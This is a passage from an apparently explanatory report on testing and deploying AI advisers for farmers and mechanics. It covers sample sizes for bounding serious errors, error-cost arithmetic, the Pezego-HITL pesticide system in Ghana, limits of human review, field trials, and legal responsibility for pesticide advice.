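Errors also differ in the harm they do. A wrong part number may mean a second trip to the shop, but a wrong isolation procedure can kill a mechanic. An average score can hide a few serious errors, so the tester should define them in advance and count them separately. Singh and colleagues applied a similar rule to their training data, excluding any answer that recommended a banned pesticide or left out a required safety instruction.

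The test should cover the whole service, including any speech recognition and document search, and it needs repeating when the developer changes the model or the government changes the rules.

### How many questions a test needs

If a model makes serious errors at a rate r, and the questions are independent, the chance that it makes none in n questions is

(1 − r)ⁿ

A model that makes a serious error on 5 percent of questions would answer 60 questions without one about 4.6 percent of the time. Finding no serious errors in 60 questions therefore rules out error rates above about 5 percent with 95 percent confidence, but not rates of 3 or 4 percent. When a test finds no serious errors, the highest rate it can't rule out at that confidence is roughly 3 divided by the number of questions.

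| Questions without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible (%) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26 |
| 60 | 4.9 |
| 300 | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 |

Small tests can reveal a bad model but can't establish that a good one is safe. Researchers at Penn State Extension asked eight models ten questions each about growing cucumbers and got inconsistent results, according to *AI Tools Show Lacking When it comes to Agricultural Decision-Making* (2026). A model that makes serious errors on a quarter of such questions could still answer all ten perfectly. The sesame farmer's months of good advice were also a small sample, and perhaps little of that advice concerned herbicides.

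The 300 questions must all concern the risk being tested. If only 30 of them are about pesticides, the model could make no serious errors in the test and still make them on nearly 10 percent of pesticide questions in use. Asking the same 60 questions five times doesn't help much, because the repeats don't test the model on new situations.

Even a model whose true rate of serious errors is 0.5 percent, half the limit, also has only a 22 percent chance of getting through 300 questions without one. If it makes one, the tester needs about 470 questions in total, with no further serious errors, to rule out a rate of 1 percent. Testers should plan for 470 from the start, since adding questions only after a failure makes it easier for a bad model to pass. At ten minutes per reference answer, 470 questions would take practitioners about 78 hours.

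### What an error costs

Whether 90 percent accuracy is good enough depends on what a right answer is worth and what a wrong one costs. If a right answer saves b dollars and a wrong one costs c dollars, a model with accuracy p is worth on average

p × b − (1 − p) × c

per answer. The table applies this to two tasks, with invented figures.

| | Line in a parts list | Pesticide dose |
|---|---|---|
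| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Saving from a right answer | $4 | $30 |
| Cost of a wrong answer | $20 | $5,000 |
| Average value per answer | +$1.60 | −$473 |
| Accuracy needed to break even | 83.3% | 99.4% |

For the parts list, a right answer saves a mechanic a few minutes, and a wrong one means having to return the wrong part. For the pesticide, a right answer saves a trip to an adviser, but a wrong one can destroy part of the crop. The break-even accuracy, c/(b + c), where b is the benefit of a right answer and c is the harm from a wrong one, is also how confident a model should be before it answers instead of abstaining.

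Averages in dollars leave out some harms. A dose that poisons the person spraying it isn't acceptable just because enough other farmers save money. The parts list would also need to be much more accurate if mechanics fitted a wrong brake part without noticing.

### Pezego-HITL in Ghana

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pest adviser that combines automatic checks with human review. A farmer photographs the damage, and the system looks for an answer that an agricultural officer has already approved for the same crop, pest and growth stage. If it finds a close enough match, it reuses that answer. Otherwise, it searches a pesticide database and has GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, draft advice. An automatic check compares the draft with the list of registered pesticides, the crop's growth stage and the dose limits, and then an officer approves or edits it.

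Li and colleagues tested five set-ups on 1,240 simulated pest reports. A larger model, GPT-5.5 Pro, judged whether each answer complied with every rule.

| Set-up | Answers that complied with every rule (%) |
|---|---|
| Model alone | 62 |
| Model with document search | 71 |
| Model with database queries | 83 |
| Several models that check and rewrite drafts | 89 |
| Full Pezego-HITL system | 94 |

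Database queries produced the largest gain. Searching for similar text can find a page about the right chemical but can't reliably establish whether a farmer may use it on a particular crop at a particular stage. Even the full system broke at least one rule in about 74 cases, or 6 percent.

On 135 reports that officers had reviewed, the judge caught 16 of the 19 drafts that needed a real correction and wrongly flagged 2 others. (The paper gives the judge's accuracy as 91.9 percent, but these counts imply 96.3.) Because the judge missed 3 bad drafts, the 94 percent may be somewhat too high.

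The officers' decisions are better evidence, although the reports came from training sessions. They accepted 116 of the 135 drafts (86 percent), including 14 in which they changed only the wording. Of the 19 they corrected, 16 involved the choice or dose of pesticide. Many of these corrections added details such as a local brand name or the amount to mix in a knapsack sprayer, so a correction doesn't always mean the draft was dangerous. But about one draft in eight needed work on its pesticide advice, where mistakes matter most.

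Li and colleagues surveyed 30 officers and 36 farmers instead of measuring yields. Most of them thought the system was useful, and a large majority of the farmers believed it had saved most of their crops. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much the farmers would have lost without the system.

### What human review can catch

The 86 percent acceptance rate may overstate the share of drafts that were right, because officers could have missed some errors. Only 8 of the 30 officers said they consult manuals, while 27 said they usually identify pests by eye and experience. An officer can recognise a common pest this way but can't confirm an unfamiliar dose.

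Reviewers may also defer to a model that is usually right, and after fifty good drafts in a row they may approve the next one without looking up the figure. A deployer can measure this by mixing in drafts with known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, as *KrishokTech* did with its automatic dose checker. Singh and colleagues filled 10 percent of the review queue with answers that reviewers had already scored, to check whether the reviewers' standards had drifted.

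Even careful review may not be enough when errors are very costly. In the pesticide example above, suppose an agronomist charges $10 to check each answer and catches and corrects 95 percent of the errors. One answer in 200 is still wrong, which costs an average of $25 per answer, and the service loses about $5 on each one. If the agronomist catches and corrects 99 percent, the service gains about $15 per answer.

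Experts' time is also scarce. The officers in Ghana each supported an average of 1,481 farmers. If every farmer sent two questions a season and each check took five minutes, an officer would need 247 hours, or about six working weeks. In the simulation, the system reused approved answers for 60 percent of the reports, which would reduce the checking time to about 100 hours. But with reuse, one mistaken approval can reach every farmer with the same pest, crop and growth stage.

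The more thoroughly officers check a model's drafts, the less time they save. Suppose an officer takes 15 minutes to write advice from scratch, and 14 percent of the model's drafts need 15 minutes of rewriting. If checking each draft takes 5 minutes, an answer takes about 7 minutes on average. If the officer looks up every chemical and dose, checking might take 12 minutes, and the saving shrinks to less than a minute. Li and colleagues recorded how much text the officers changed but did not report how long the checks took.

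Thin documentation also makes a model's answers harder to check, because the reviewer doesn't have the missing documents either. If nobody has published the bearing clearance for an old pump, a mechanic can't check the model's figure by looking it up and has to measure a good pump or ask someone who has repaired one.

### Results in the field

In 2024, researchers used ChatGPT-4o, a general-purpose model, to manage maize plots for a whole growing season in a Nebraska farm management competition. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (2026) reports that the yield ranked in the top third of participants, most of them experienced growers. The plots used irrigation water less efficiently than average, and simple grain-selling decisions made by people, not the model, reduced profits.

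This is a good result for a 2024 model, but the conditions were favourable. Maize in Nebraska is well documented, the team supplied soil and weather data, and researchers sometimes adjusted the advice. The model did poorly when information such as irrigation costs or differences within the field was missing, as it often would be on a small farm elsewhere.

Other field studies measure use more than results. *Kissan-Dost* (2026) describes a chatbot that sends cotton farmers advice based on soil sensors and weather forecasts. Farmers largely stopped using a dashboard by its second week but used the chatbot almost every day in the 15 days after that. When farmers use a chatbot this often, both its good and bad advice reach the field.

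Farmers don't always act on what they read. 60 Decibels found that 49 percent of the actions Farmer.Chat users reported taking matched the service's recommendations fully or partly. In the survey of 800 farmers described in *Building AI-based advisory services for smallholder farmers*, half of those who had not applied the advice said it was because they lacked money or supplies. A correct recommendation for a product that the local shop doesn't stock is of little use, and it should score lower in a local test.

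There is even less evidence on machinery and building. Most published studies measure only whether experts liked the answers. A convincing trial would record whether repairs held and whether inspectors found fewer defects.

### Who is answerable

In the United States, the person who applies a pesticide has to follow its label, whatever a model recommended. EPA's *Introduction to Pesticide Labels* explains that labels are legally enforceable. The federal regulation reproduced by FindLaw makes it unlawful for "any person" to use a registered pesticide in a way inconsistent with its labeling, so a farmer who sprays twice the permitted dose on a chatbot's advice has broken the law.

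The California Department of Pesticide Regulation's *Agricultural Pest Control Adviser License Packet* (2026) requires a licence for anyone who offers recommendations on agricultural pest control, except certain officials, and growers making decisions about their own land. Applicants need relevant education and at least 70 percent on each required exam. A model could probably score that high, but the licence also makes a named person responsible. Section 12003 of the California Food and Agricultural Code requires a written recommendation to include the dosage, a warning of any damage the adviser should reasonably expect, and the adviser's signature.

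A grower who consults only a chatbot has no such signature to rely on. The licence packet does not mention software, so it doesn't settle whether a company that offers pesticide advice through a chatbot needs a licensed adviser. A cautious company would have a licensed adviser approve each recommendation.

US states license professional engineers, and an engineer who seals a structural drawing takes professional responsibility for it even if software did the calculations. The seal protects people only if the engineer has enough time and information to check the work, so a firm that uses a model to triple the number of drawings each engineer seals may weaken the safeguard without breaking any rule.

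### When no expert is available

A model that gives worse advice than a good agronomist may still improve on the advice a farmer would otherwise get. Before using Pezego, 24 of the 36 farmers surveyed in Ghana had at times bought sprays from a local shop without advice. Kenya has fewer than one extension officer per 1,000 farmers, and 87 percent of the Farmer.Chat users surveyed there said they could not easily find a good alternative to it.

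In the pesticide example, suppose farmers who guess choose the right dose 70 percent of the time and a model does so 90 percent of the time. At $5,000 each, errors would cost an average of $1,500 per decision with guessing and $500 with the model. Refusing to deploy the model because it falls short of 99.4 percent would leave these farmers worse off. But if the pest would do only $300 of damage, not spraying is better than either option, and a service that makes spraying easier could do harm even while it improves the average dose.

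The farmers who use these services may not be the ones with the least access to experts. About half of the Farmer.Chat users surveyed had a university, polytechnic or similar education, and 19 of the 36 farmers in Ghana had at times travelled to find an extension officer. For them, one alternative to the model is an officer's advice that arrives late.

Randomised trials can measure what difference a service makes to the people who actually get it. Abate (2025), in *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI*, registered a trial of Farmer.Chat in 600 Kenyan villages, half of which get help installing the app. It will compare farming practices, yields and incomes, and is due to end in March 2027. J-PAL's *LLM-Powered Digital Advisory Services for Agripreneurs and Smallholders* describes the pilot for another Kenyan trial, scheduled to run until January 2027. Deployment has not waited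 for the results. Digital Green's chatbot has already reached 460,000 farmers and extension workers in five countries, according to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*
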